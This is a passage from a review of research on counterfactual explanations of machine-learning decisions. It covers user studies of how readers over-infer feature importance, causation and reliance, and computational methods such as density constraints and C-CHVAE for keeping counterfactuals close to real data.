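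For feature importance and model architecture, people who wrongly drew a conclusion from missing information were significantly more confident than those who recognised that it was missing. For counterfactuals there was no significant difference, which is somewhat reassuring because they did not produce the clear overconfidence seen with the bar chart. But it also means that readers of counterfactuals could not use their confidence to tell whether a conclusion about importance was supported. On the explicated statement, in contrast, those who answered correctly were more confident.

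A related concern is the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people who read explanations of a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The explanations were SHAP feature attributions, not counterfactuals. They ran a moderated study with 40 people and an online study with 107 people, all of whom had at least an undergraduate degree.

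Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests, coloured to show how each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. They could load more requests and try out hypothetical ones. They then wrote a description of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

In the online study, the average rating rose from 4.33 without explanations to 4.75 with them, then fell to 3.64 by the end. Participants got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. 72% of the online participants and 63% of the supervised ones gave a lower rating at the end than after exploring the explanations.

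In the classic experiments on the illusion, explaining was enough to make people lower their ratings of their own understanding. This also happened in the supervised study, where 48% lowered their ratings after writing their descriptions. In the online study, ratings did not fall significantly until people saw how badly they had done. Almost anyone who learns that they got five or six of eight questions wrong will think less of their own understanding, so the online result shows that people had overrated themselves but is weaker evidence for the illusion in its original sense.

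How far this carries over to counterfactuals is uncertain. A single counterfactual gives readers far less information than a table they can explore, so they have more gaps to fill. But participants in the four-way comparison complained that counterfactuals lacked detail, and people who notice this may be less likely to think they have understood the whole model. One observation by Chromik and colleagues is relevant to the risk of extrapolation. Of the six participants who thought aloud as they worked, some assumed that a feature's effect always ran in one direction. When they came across cases that broke this pattern, they judged the model illogical instead of revising their assumption.

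### Advice for a friend who wants a higher salary

Tešić and Hahn tested whether counterfactuals change what people believe about the world, and not just about the model. Their participants imagined that a friend, Tom, had asked for advice on increasing his salary, and then considered nine features one at a time. An advanced degree and the sector Tom worked in were plausible causes of a higher salary. An office plant and a smart watch seemed irrelevant. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse were more likely to be effects of a high salary. The other two features were hours of sleep and frequent skiing.

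The experiment had 93 participants, whom the researchers divided at random into three groups.

- The control group (30 people) read only that a range of factors are related to a higher salary.
- The prediction group (31 people) read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The explanation group (32 people) read the same prediction, together with a counterfactual for each feature, such as the earlier example about the office plant.

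All participants answered the same questions on scales from 0 to 100. The "expectation" question asked whether employees with the feature would also tend to have a higher salary. The "action" question asked whether the participant would recommend that Tom acquire the feature in the hope of increasing his salary. A third question measured confidence in the expectation answer. The expectation and action questions separate the belief that a feature predicts a higher salary from the belief that acquiring it would raise one's salary, which are easy to confuse. Renting a penthouse, for example, should score high on expectation because it is a good sign of a high salary, but low on action because it would not lead to a raise.

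Participants in the explanation group gave significantly higher recommendations than those in either of the other groups (p < .001 for both comparisons). The prediction alone made no significant difference (p = .74). Both groups that heard about the AI system considered the features better predictors of salary than the control group did, but the counterfactuals added nothing significant to the effect of the prediction (p = .36). So the counterfactuals made participants more willing to recommend a plant, but didn't noticeably strengthen their belief that plants are a sign of a high salary.

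The increase appeared for most features, but not for degree or sector. Participants in the control group already recommended those strongly, which left little room for an increase.

### The size and reliability of the effect

Tešić and Hahn report an effect size of η² = .03, meaning that group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation in answers. They call this effect relatively small and consider the first experiment underpowered, with too few participants to reliably detect an effect of that size.

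The figure also gives a clue to how they analysed the data. For the type of test they used, the usual formula is

η² = (H − k + 1) / (n − k),

where H is the test statistic, k the number of groups and n the number of observations. For the action question, H was 27 and k was 3. The formula gives .03 if n is 837, which is 93 participants times nine features, but .28 if n is 93. The tests therefore appear to have treated every rating as a separate observation. But nine ratings from one person are not independent, since someone who recommends things freely will tend to do so throughout. Treating them as independent makes the p-values too small. It also makes 3% a poor guide to the size of the shift for any one feature, because the total variation includes the large differences between, say, a degree and a plant.

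Tešić and Hahn first tried a statistical model that accounts for differences between people, but abandoned it because the data did not meet its assumption of normally distributed errors.

They then ran a larger experiment with 271 people in six groups of about 45. Three groups repeated the original conditions, and the other three also saw a warning. Without the warning, the explanation group again gave higher recommendations than the prediction group, and their expectations again did not differ significantly. The appendix to Tešić and Hahn's preprint gives p = .02 for the difference in recommendations, but that test probably has the same problem, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Finding the same pattern in new participants is stronger evidence than either p-value. This time the prediction alone also raised recommendations above those of the control group, so the counterfactuals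 were not the only reason people gave higher recommendations. The version published in the journal *Patterns* contains only these two experiments.

### Whether a recommendation shows a causal belief

The argument that counterfactuals changed causal beliefs depends on the action question. There is a good case for using this question to measure causal beliefs, since it makes little sense to recommend something "with the hope of increasing his salary" unless it might increase the salary. For some features, the question also told participants to assume that Tom had the resources, so that they would not just weigh costs against benefits. As the design anticipated, participants gave the penthouse and the expensive clothes high scores on the expectation question and low scores on the action question.

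But participants could recommend the plant more often without firmly believing that it raises pay. An office plant is cheap and harmless, so a person who thinks there is a tiny chance it might help could reasonably tell Tom to buy one. The caveat about resources removes one reason not to, and may encourage this kind of thinking. Participants may also have taken the counterfactual as a hint from the researchers and gone along with it without believing that plants raise salaries. In a conversation about how Tom could earn more, mentioning an office plant would normally imply that it was relevant. A direct question about whether owning a plant causes higher pay would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

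The experiment also doesn't isolate the counterfactual format. The prediction group never learned whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction, and its instructions stressed that participants did not know how important each factor was to the system. The explanation group learned the direction from the counterfactuals and received no such reminder. A plain statement that the system gives higher predictions to people with office plants might have had the same effect. It is therefore safer to attribute the result to explanations that link a feature to a better prediction than to the "if … would have" form in particular.

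### Whether invented explanations exaggerate the effect

Tešić and Hahn used no actual AI system in the experiment. They made up the features and explanations to cover causes, effects and irrelevant items, which let them control exactly what participants read. Each participant in the explanation group read nine counterfactuals, and in every one a single change, whether it involved a master's degree or an office plant, was enough to move Tom over the threshold. With a real model, this could happen for someone right at the decision boundary, but a method that looks for the nearest counterfactual would normally return one or two changes, not a list in which every change works. Participants saw no example of a feature that made no difference, and reading about nine successful changes in a row may have persuaded some of them that the system had discovered something.

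The invented features could also have made the effect smaller. Most adults know something about salaries and have reasons to doubt that a plant affects salaries. Patients reading about an unfamiliar blood marker would have no such reasons for doubt. Tešić and Hahn predict that the effect will be at least as large in unfamiliar fields, because recommendations rose consistently for the features that people had thought only weakly related to salary. They also suggest that counterfactuals with several features might affect causal beliefs less than the single-feature ones they used, since people tend to find simpler explanations more convincing. Their data cover only one familiar subject and one type of explanation, so they support neither prediction.

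The results therefore show that a true statement about a model can make people more willing to act on a correlation, but not how often a lender's or a hospital's explanations would have this effect.

### Warnings and additional explanations

The warning in the larger experiment was a short note that AI systems learn correlations, and that a feature correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause one. The explanation group also read that the explanations were about these correlations and not the actual causes. The control group, which had heard nothing about AI, saw a general version of the warning.

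The note significantly lowered recommendations in the explanation group (p = .01), to about the level of the prediction groups, from which they no longer differed significantly. It made no significant difference in the other groups. This supports the view that the action question at least partly measures causal belief, since a reminder about causation reduced recommendations only where the counterfactuals had raised them. However, participants may also have taken the note as a sign of which answers the researchers considered correct.

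The correction was incomplete. In the comparisons in Tešić and Hahn's appendix, people who had read the counterfactuals and the note still gave significantly higher recommendations than the control groups. The note appears to have removed only the added effect of the counterfactuals, leaving the effect of the prediction itself. Participants also saw the note twice, on a separate page at the start and again before the questions, whereas a bank would probably print such a warning once, in small type.

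Such a note also needs careful wording when the reader wants to change the model's decision. If a lender's model favoured people with office plants, buying one would change the decision, even though it would not make the applicant any more able to repay. A warning that the feature "does not cause" the outcome would therefore be wrong if the reader took "the outcome" to mean approval rather than repayment.

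As another remedy for mistakes about the model, Xuan, Small and colleagues had suggested giving readers complementary explanations, such as a bar chart of feature importance, to supply what the counterfactual lacks. They doubted that a list of limitations would be enough, because each explanation leaves out so much. *Explanation Navigator* tested their suggestion in small-scale interviews, and the remedy did not reliably work.

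Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi showed the nine interviewees a dashboard with a counterfactual, SHAP values and curves that plotted how Alex's score would change as one feature varied. Together these contained the answers to all four questions, but the interviewees tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One interviewee had decided from a curve that Alex's number of loans was helping his score, and took its absence from the counterfactual as further proof. Wachter and colleagues had warned against reading meaning into such an absence.

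The interviewees then asked a chatbot questions, and it replied with additional explanations. One interviewee still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones after reading an explanation of feature importance. The chatbot had given the right information but had not pointed out that the original inference was unsupported.

The researchers therefore built a version that first states why the current explanation cannot answer the user's question and then provides one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this version significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The study covered feature importance and the single-feature curves but not counterfactuals, so a similar benefit for counterfactuals is reasonable to expect but untested. The result is consistent with that of the correlation note, since in both cases people did better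 when they were told explicitly which conclusion to avoid.

### Offering several counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) ran a laboratory study with 112 participants, using a loan application. People who received several counterfactuals scored higher on objective understanding and satisfaction than those who received one. The researchers had worried that a longer list might confuse people without relevant knowledge, so they also designed an interface to help users compare the examples. The evidence for these comparison features was more tentative and came mainly from participants' written comments.

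A higher score for objective understanding does not necessarily mean fewer false beliefs. Bove (2023), in a thesis on explanations for non-expert users, treats objective understanding and subjective satisfaction as the two dimensions of intelligibility. According to Xuan, Small and colleagues, the test in the study of several counterfactuals assessed whether users could identify the information as a counterfactual. This is worth checking because a reader who mistakes a hypothetical case for a description of a real customer will misunderstand everything else. But a person can pass such a test and still believe that the features in the counterfactual are the most important ones. *Counterfactual Diversity*, an experiment with 208 online workers that varied the number of counterfactuals and the features they changed, measured understanding differently, by asking people to predict the model's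 output.

Showing several counterfactuals should help most to correct the belief that there is only one way to get a better decision. The effect on beliefs about feature importance is harder to predict. If the lender offers "income 50", "debt 5" and "income 44 and debt 7", each feature appears in two of the three suggestions, and the applicant may conclude that they matter equally, although debt has twice the weight. If income appeared in every suggestion, the list might strengthen the impression that income is what the lender cares about.

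The salary experiments give some reason to doubt that showing several counterfactuals prevents the causal belief. Participants in the explanation group saw nine counterfactuals, each with a different feature, and still became more willing to recommend the office plant. Tešić and Hahn did not compare nine counterfactuals with one, so the longer list may have weakened or strengthened the effect.

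## Experiments on predicting a model and relying on it

Someone who understands how a model decides should be able to predict its output on new cases and know when to trust it. Many researchers therefore test what people can do with an explanation instead of asking what they believe. Participants study a model's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predict its output on cases shown without explanations. To test reliance, researchers include some wrong outputs and count how often participants follow them.

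A prediction test can detect a false belief about a model only if it includes cases where that belief leads to a wrong prediction. In the loan example, an applicant who read "income 50" and concluded that only income matters would predict approval for someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 15. That prediction is wrong under Model A, so this case would reveal the mistake. But the applicant would correctly predict approval for an income of 60 and a debt of 10, so a test made up of such cases would miss it.

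Good tests of this kind are scarce. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, cite a survey in which only 7% of papers on counterfactual explanations compared alternative methods in user tests. They add that many user studies had too few participants, unbalanced materials or unsuitable statistics.

### House prices and interval counterfactuals

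A point counterfactual gives a single changed input, while an interval counterfactual gives a range of values for each feature. In the mathematical analysis by Günther and colleagues, a box of values that all lead to the same decision was informative even when a single point was not. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people benefit from the extra information.

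The researchers recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Nearly all had a university degree. The model was a random forest that estimated house prices in a synthetic dataset modelled on the Dutch housing market, using ten features such as living area, garden size and year of construction. It explained 77% of the variation in price among houses outside its training data. The researchers chose a decent model rather than an excellent one so that participants would have some reason not to defer to it every time.

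Each participant belonged to one of four groups:

- The control group received no explanations.
- The feature-importance group saw SHAP scores.
- The point group saw the nearest change to the house that would lower the model's estimate by 50,000.
- The interval group saw ranges of feature values that would lower it by that amount. Each range covered 10% of the feature's full spread in the data.

All participants completed the same three blocks of trials.

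| Block | What participants saw | What they did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (20 houses) | The house, the AI's estimate and any explanation | Estimated the true price | Only the interval group was significantly more accurate than the control group |
| 2 (20 houses) | The house alone, with the AI's estimate and any explanation after they answered | Estimated the true price and the AI's estimate | No significant differences |
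| 3 (30 houses) | The house alone, with three features hidden in half of the trials | Chose whether they or the AI should estimate the price | With all features visible, only the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group |

Interval counterfactuals reduced people's errors, but it is unclear whether they did so more than point counterfactuals. In the first block, errors with interval counterfactuals were 0.164 lower on a standardised scale than in the control group. The reductions for point counterfactuals (0.123, p = .079) and feature importance (0.097, p = .163) were not statistically significant. Röber and colleagues call interval explanations superior to the other types, but they also report that the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another.

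The first block also cannot show whether participants understood the model or deferred to it. They could see the AI's estimate, and since the model was fairly good, anyone who moved closer to that estimate would usually have become more accurate. The interval group's later readiness to let the AI answer would fit with deference.

The second block is a better test of understanding, because people had to predict the AI's estimate without help. None of the explanations made them significantly better at this, and Röber and colleagues conclude that little understanding carried over to new houses. However, every group had already seen the AI's estimates for 20 houses, and saw its estimate for each new house after answering. The result therefore means that explanations added nothing detectable to what people could learn from examples alone.

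In the third block, participants lost points for inaccurate estimates, and a higher score improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. They tended to make larger errors when they answered themselves than when they chose the AI, so the interval group's greater reliance on it was probably sensible on average. But that does not prove they understood the model, since people may also rely on a system because its explanations look precise. To distinguish the two, the researchers would have needed to give some participants a worse model and see whether they relied on it less. The model's accuracy was the same for everyone, which the researchers name as a limitation. When three features were hidden, all groups chose the AI more than half the time, with no significant differences between the explanation groups and the control group.

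### Predicting insulin advice and driving limits

Earlier studies had also produced mixed results. In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 45 people in the Netherlands to imagine having type 1 diabetes and using a system that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. The system was fictitious and followed fixed rules, such as advising a higher dose for people who had slept less than six hours.

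One group received no explanations. Another saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been correct and one where different advice had been correct. The third group read counterfactual rules, such as one giving the temperature above which the advice would have changed. These rules resemble interval counterfactuals because they cover a range of values.

After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and chose which of three factors had decided it. Those who had read the rules identified the decisive factor significantly more often than either of the other groups (p < .001), but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice (p = .264). Many participants said afterwards that they found it difficult to apply the explanations to new situations.

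Participants' success in identifying decisive factors was partly due to the design. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and assumed that an algorithm could pick out the most relevant factor, so participants were right to treat the factor in the explanation as the important one. That inference can fail with a real counterfactual method. The control group also identified nearly 70% of the decisive factors, compared with 33% expected from guessing, so common sense alone was enough to identify many of them.

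Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, did find a gain in prediction. Their 127 participants tested a simulated app that calculated whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full. Participants first judged 40 people, seeing the app's decision after each answer. They then judged 40 more without feedback.

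During practice, one group read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. Across both phases, the counterfactual group predicted correctly 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the counterfactual and control groups differed significantly (p = .003), by about two correct answers in every 40. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so even the counterfactual group had a weak grasp of the app.

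The type of feature mattered more than the type of explanation. Between practice and test, people improved on the two categorical features, gender and stomach fullness, but not on the three continuous ones, units, weight and duration. This pattern did not depend significantly on which explanations people had read, so the improvement probably came from seeing many cases. Warren and colleagues suggest that features with more distinct values are harder, since their materials contained 60 different durations but only two genders. Income and debt are also continuous, so a typical counterfactual about a loan involves the kind of feature that people found difficult.

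### A game that rewards better choices

Counterfactual explanations showed their clearest benefits in a web game described in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022). Kuhl and colleagues also used the game to compare nearest and realistic counterfactuals. Players keep a pack of aliens and choose how many leaves from each of five plants to feed them. A decision tree determines whether the pack grows or shrinks. After every two rounds, all players see a summary of their choices, and those in the counterfactual group also see a choice that would have led to a better result.

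In the first experiment, which had 39 participants after exclusions, growth depended on a combination of three plants. Every player in the control group started with 20 aliens and ended the 12 rounds with two, the minimum pack size, while the counterfactual group improved steadily. In the second experiment, with 43 participants and only two relevant plants, some control players also improved, but the counterfactual group improved much faster.

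This is good evidence that counterfactuals help people get better results from a model, but weaker evidence that they help people understand it, because the counterfactual nearly gave players the answer. A player told that five leaves of a certain plant would have been better can feed the aliens five leaves next time without knowing why that works.

The researchers therefore also asked which plants had mattered. In the first experiment, the counterfactual group did significantly better on this question. In the second, the groups did not differ significantly on it, despite the gap in performance. The researchers suspect that their scoring was too coarse, since all players in the counterfactual group recognised the importance of the plant that drove growth, compared with 57% of the control group. But they also think users are very unlikely to be able to form an accurate picture of a whole system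 from a few explanations of single outcomes.

### Feeling of understanding and actual performance

Several of these studies measured both performance and people's own impressions. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) did so with the driving app and an equivalent app about the safety of chemicals. In the first experiment, 177 people rated how helpful each explanation was as they read it, then predicted decisions in new cases.

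| Study | Comparison | Performance | Impressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Counterfactual rules and no explanation | No significant difference in predicting advice | Higher self-rated understanding with rules |
| Warren and colleagues | Counterfactuals and plain descriptions | Better predictions with counterfactuals | No significant difference in satisfaction or trust |
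| Warren and colleagues | Counterfactual and causal explanations | No significant difference in predictions | Higher satisfaction and trust with counterfactuals |
| Celar and Byrne | Counterfactual and causal explanations | No significant difference in predictions | Counterfactuals rated more helpful |
| *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, simpler game | Counterfactuals and a summary of choices | Better play, but no significant difference in naming relevant plants | Counterfactuals rated more helpful |

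People's impressions were a poor guide to what they had learned, and they were not always too favourable. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the counterfactual group predicted better than the control group but was not significantly more satisfied. It was more satisfied than the causal group, although its predictions were not significantly better.

Van der Waa and colleagues also checked whether people who felt they understood the system were better at predicting it. The correlation was almost exactly zero (r = −.007). The sample of 45 people is too small to exclude a true correlation of up to about .3 in either direction, but it rules out a strong one.

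The mismatch does not prove that counterfactuals make people overconfident. In the insulin study, people who read the rules did get better at identifying decisive factors, so their greater sense of understanding was partly justified. Celar and Byrne's participants found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but were no more confident in the predictions they made afterwards (p = .34).

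### Following advice that is wrong

In a second experiment with 45 other people, van der Waa and colleagues gave the insulin system some incorrect thresholds, so that a third of its advice was wrong. Participants learned from feedback in the practice trials that the system made mistakes. They then saw its advice in 30 new situations, with or without an explanation, and chose a dose each time.

People who saw explanations followed the advice more often than the control group, but did not make significantly more correct decisions (p = .192). Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. Their measure of how often people followed advice did not separate right advice from wrong, but the two results together support this conclusion, because accuracy would have risen by the same amount if all the extra compliance had been with correct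 advice. The evidence is weaker for counterfactual rules than for past examples. The difference between the rules and no explanation was barely significant (p = .049), even after the researchers excluded one participant who rarely followed the advice.

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, report a more favourable result. Seven therapists and ten students without clinical experience watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth. They gave an initial assessment of the quality of the movement, saw a neural network's output, and then gave a final assessment. Every participant used two versions of the system. One showed a chart of the three most important features, and the other added written counterfactuals, such as how far a joint angle would have to change for the network to give a different score.

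Each version presented eight outputs, five of them wrong. Adding counterfactuals led people to accept fewer wrong outputs, but also fewer right ones.

| Participants | Wrong outputs shown | Fewer accepted with counterfactuals | Right outputs shown | Fewer accepted with counterfactuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laypeople | 50 | 28 | 30 | 4 |
| Therapists | 35 | 11 | 21 | 6 |

The laypeople became much more sceptical of wrong outputs than of right ones, which suggests the counterfactuals helped them spot errors. For the therapists, the reduction was about 30% of the outputs shown for both right and wrong outputs, which looks more like general doubt.

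Because five of the eight outputs were wrong, anything that makes users doubt the model more is likely to improve their decisions. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, adding counterfactuals would lead to more correct decisions only if the model were wrong more than about 19% of the time for laypeople and about 48% for therapists. The network performed far better in ordinary testing than on the cases chosen for the experiment. Its average F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for unnecessary movements.

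Participants also trusted the system less with counterfactuals (45 out of 100) than with the chart alone (74). Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the percentage of outputs that were right, 37.5%. But participants also found the version with counterfactuals more frustrating and effortful, and one therapist said the text could be confusing, which may partly explain the lower trust.

These results do not contradict the insulin study, because Van der Waa and colleagues compared explained advice with unexplained advice, whereas Lee and Chew compared two kinds of explained advice and had no condition in which people saw only the network's output. Explanations could increase reliance, with counterfactuals increasing it less than a feature chart does. Even with counterfactuals, the laypeople's assessments became worse after they saw wrong outputs, although by less than with the chart alone.

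### Why the results conflict

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. In the alien game, players try to improve on their own last choice, and a counterfactual gives them exactly the information they need. In the insulin and house-price studies, people predict outputs for cases that the explanations did not cover, so they have to generalise.

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* emphasises interactivity instead. Its players acted, received feedback and acted again, whereas participants in an earlier study that found no benefit read a series of explanations before a separate test. The driving study supports this idea, since its participants guessed before each explanation and improved slightly. But participants in the second block of the house-price experiment also guessed before seeing each explanation, and they showed no measurable gain over the control group. Their model was more complicated,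 with ten features and a price to estimate instead of a yes-or-no decision, so interactivity may help only when the model is simple enough to learn.

When people are familiar with a subject, their predictions may not show what they have learned about the model. In the first experiment by Celar and Byrne, participants predicted 66% of decisions correctly for the driving app but only 56% for the chemical app, although the researchers had built both from the same cases and changed only the labels. In another experiment, with 184 people, the apps always gave the opposite of the correct decision. After participants had studied 16 such decisions with explanations, their predictions matched the driving app's decisions in only 42% of new cases, which is worse than guessing. They apparently predicted what a sensible app would decide instead of what this one would. They were also more confident about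 driving than about chemicals.

A high prediction score in a familiar subject may therefore mean only that the model agrees with common sense. Loan applicants would likewise predict a lender's decisions from their own ideas about lending. If the lender's model behaved unexpectedly, as model C does when it refuses incomes of 55 or more, they would predict wrongly and might still feel sure of their predictions.

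The choice of measure can also reverse a result. When Celar and Byrne asked 173 people whether they themselves would be prepared to drive or handle the chemical, rather than what the app would decide, counterfactuals led to more accurate decisions than causal explanations (p < .03), where "accurate" means agreeing with the app. This was true only for good outcomes, such as being under the limit; for bad outcomes, causal explanations worked better. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more force when it mentions the bad outcome. If so, counterfactuals may work less well than causal explanations in rejection letters, since "you would have been approved" mentions only the good outcome.

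### What a null result on prediction can show

If people who received counterfactuals predict a model's decisions no better than people who did not, the explanations conveyed little about how the model decides, at least under the conditions of the test. This is evidence against the claim that counterfactuals give lay users a working understanding of a model, but it does not show that the explanations misled them. Users may have formed no new beliefs, or some may have formed true beliefs and others false ones, so that the effects cancelled out in the average.

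A null result does not rule out that people were misled, either, because the control group may already have held the same false belief. Someone who has seen no explanation may still assume that a lender decides mainly on income, and would then make the same wrong predictions as someone who drew that conclusion from "income 50". The insulin study also had only about 15 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

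Researchers would need to look at the kind of errors people make, as well as the number, to detect a particular false belief. In the loan example, they could include several applicants with high incomes and high debts, and check whether people who read "income 50" wrongly predict approval for them more often than the control group does. The studies described here mostly counted correct answers or averaged the size of errors. Röber and colleagues analysed the absolute difference between people's estimates and the AI's, which does not distinguish estimates that were too high from ones that were too low.

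A null result is more worrying when people also feel that they understand the model better, because that feeling can be false. The insulin study comes closest to showing this, although its participants did learn something about which factors were decisive.

A null result does not establish that users hold false beliefs about a model, but users who predict its decisions well may still hold some. If most of a lender's applicants have similar debts, for example, a person who thinks debt is irrelevant will predict nearly all of the decisions correctly but be wrong about the few applicants whose debts are unusually high.

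## Computational tests of counterfactuals kept close to real data

The experiments with people mostly took the counterfactuals as given and measured what readers did with them. Other researchers have tried to improve the counterfactuals, usually by keeping them close to real data, and tested the results by computer. These tests can measure how closely a counterfactual resembles real cases and how well it represents the model, but not what a reader would conclude from it.

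### Why an unconstrained search leaves the data

The basic search weighs only the model's output and the distance from the original case, and neither depends on which cases occur in reality. If the model's score keeps rising for grades above the highest in the data, the search can return one of those grades. The law-school demonstration by Wachter and colleagues, for example, returned a grade-point average of 8.4. Limiting each feature to its observed range would prevent this, but the search could still combine ordinary values in an impossible way, such as an age of 22 with 30 years in the same job.

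With images, the usual problem is a change too small to see. Suppose a classifier scores a 28 × 28 greyscale image by adding up the brightnesses of its 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, with weights of either 0.1 or −0.1. Brightening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and darkening the rest by 0.02 raises the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about 1.57. That could easily change the label, although nobody would notice the difference. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. A search for the smallest change that alters the label tends to find one, because tiny changes to many pixels add up.

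Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, computed counterfactuals for two simple classifiers of handwritten digits. In most of the unconstrained counterfactuals they show, the original digit is still recognisable and the requested one is not. These explanations are true, since the classifier does give the altered image the new label. But someone who took the image as a picture of what the classifier detects would learn very little from it.

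There is no settled line between a counterfactual and an adversarial example. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues use "adversarial example" only for changes below a set size. They also mention a definition under which a counterfactual is adversarial if the model's new label is wrong. By that definition, loan advice would be adversarial if someone who followed it would get the loan and then default.

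### Keeping the search near real cases

Artelt and Hammer add a third condition to the search:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ and p(x′, y′) ≥ δ

Here p measures how densely cases of the desired class occur around x′, and δ is the lowest density that counts as plausible. They approximate each class with a few elliptical clouds and require the counterfactual to lie far enough inside one of them. The algorithm searches each cloud separately and keeps the closest result. In their experiments, δ was the median density of the training cases in the desired class, so about half of those cases would have failed the test.

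FACE, a method Artelt and Hammer also describe, uses a real case as the counterfactual. It links sufficiently similar cases in the training data, then looks for the shortest path through these links from the applicant to someone with the desired outcome. The cases along the path serve as intermediate goals. Where data are sparse, however, the nearest suitable case may be far away.

Other methods rely on a second model, usually a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks that learn from the training data. The encoder compresses each case into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into a case. Because the decoder learned from real cases, its outputs tend to look realistic. REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019, gradually adjusts the code until the decoded case changes the classifier's output.

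*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) introduced a similar method, C-CHVAE. It samples codes at random in a widening shell around the applicant's own code, decodes them and runs the classifier on the results. Once a shell contains valid counterfactuals, the method returns the one with the closest code. Features a person cannot change, such as age, stay fixed and influence which cases count as similar. If the search leaves the range of codes seen in training, it ends without a counterfactual.

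Pawelczyk and colleagues call their counterfactuals "faithful" because they fit the data, meaning that each one is not an outlier and a chain of close neighbours connects it to correctly classified real cases. Altmeyer and colleagues use the same word for counterfactuals that reflect what the model has learned. A counterfactual can meet the first definition without meeting the second.

All these methods pay for realism with larger changes. Artelt and Hammer compared the median distance between the original case and its counterfactual, with and without the density limit:

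| Dataset | Linear classifier: nearest | Linear classifier: realistic | Decision tree: nearest | Decision tree: realistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris flowers | 1.80 | 4.06 | 1.19 | 4.06 |
| Handwritten digits | 36.74 | 110.10 | 36.69 | 114.78 |
| Wine | 5.19 | 49.59 | 3.92 | 66.92 |
| Breast cancer | 33.26 | 81.47 | 0.01 | 22.27 |
| House prices | 5.00 | 9.54 | 0.01 | 14.92 |

The distances of 0.01 probably come from cases just on the wrong side of one of the tree's cutoffs. A reader who saw such a counterfactual would correctly learn that the decision was close, but a realistic counterfactual more than a thousand times as far away would suggest that it was not.

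### The case for realism

The most common argument for accepting these larger changes is that people can follow realistic advice. Pawelczyk and colleagues imagine a bank refusing credit to a 22-year-old woman without a college degree. One method suggests reducing her credit card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 and raising her savings from 200 to 600. Another suggests raising her monthly income from 2,500 to 10,000 and reducing her other loans from five to two, which would give her a profile that almost nobody of her age and education has.

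Realistic advice can still be hard to follow. Pawelczyk and colleagues measure difficulty by how many percentiles a person would have to move on each feature. In the invented example, the first suggestion requires a total of 40 and the second 75, so the more realistic suggestion is also easier. But in their tests on two credit datasets, C-CHVAE tended to require larger moves than the other methods, though it produced fewer outliers, by up to 20 percentage points on one dataset. The data also describe different people at one time, so the existence of someone with a certain profile doesn't show that this applicant could acquire it.

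A second argument for keeping counterfactuals close to real data is that it makes them more robust. Applicants rarely end up with exactly the recommended figures, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. The nearest counterfactual leaves no margin for either, whereas a density limit often moves the counterfactual deeper into the approved region, where small deviations matter less. Altmeyer and colleagues (2023) cite research that found realistic counterfactuals are typically more robust.

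Another argument for realistic counterfactuals is that unrealistic ones can mislead users about how a model decides. Developers fit a model to real cases. Nothing in that process corrects the model's output where there are no cases, so its output there is a by-product of the fitting method. A counterfactual from such a region may accurately describe a decision that a lender has never made about anyone, while the reader assumes that it reflects how the lender treats people.

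### A realistic counterfactual that recommends more debt

The loan example shows how a realistic counterfactual can mislead as well. Suppose that every applicant in the lender's records owes exactly a quarter of their income, perhaps because people who earn more can borrow more. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 fits this pattern. For anyone who does, model A's score is

income − 2 × (income / 4) = income / 2

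Model A therefore approves real applicants once their income reaches 60. The nearest realistic counterfactual is "If your income had been 60 and your debt 15, we would have approved you." This is true and describes a typical successful applicant, but it suggests that more debt helps, or at least does no harm.

| Income | Debt | Score | Decision | Fits the pattern in the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
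| 40 | 10 | 20 | refuse | yes |
| 60 | 15 | 30 | approve | yes |
| 60 | 10 | 40 | approve | no |
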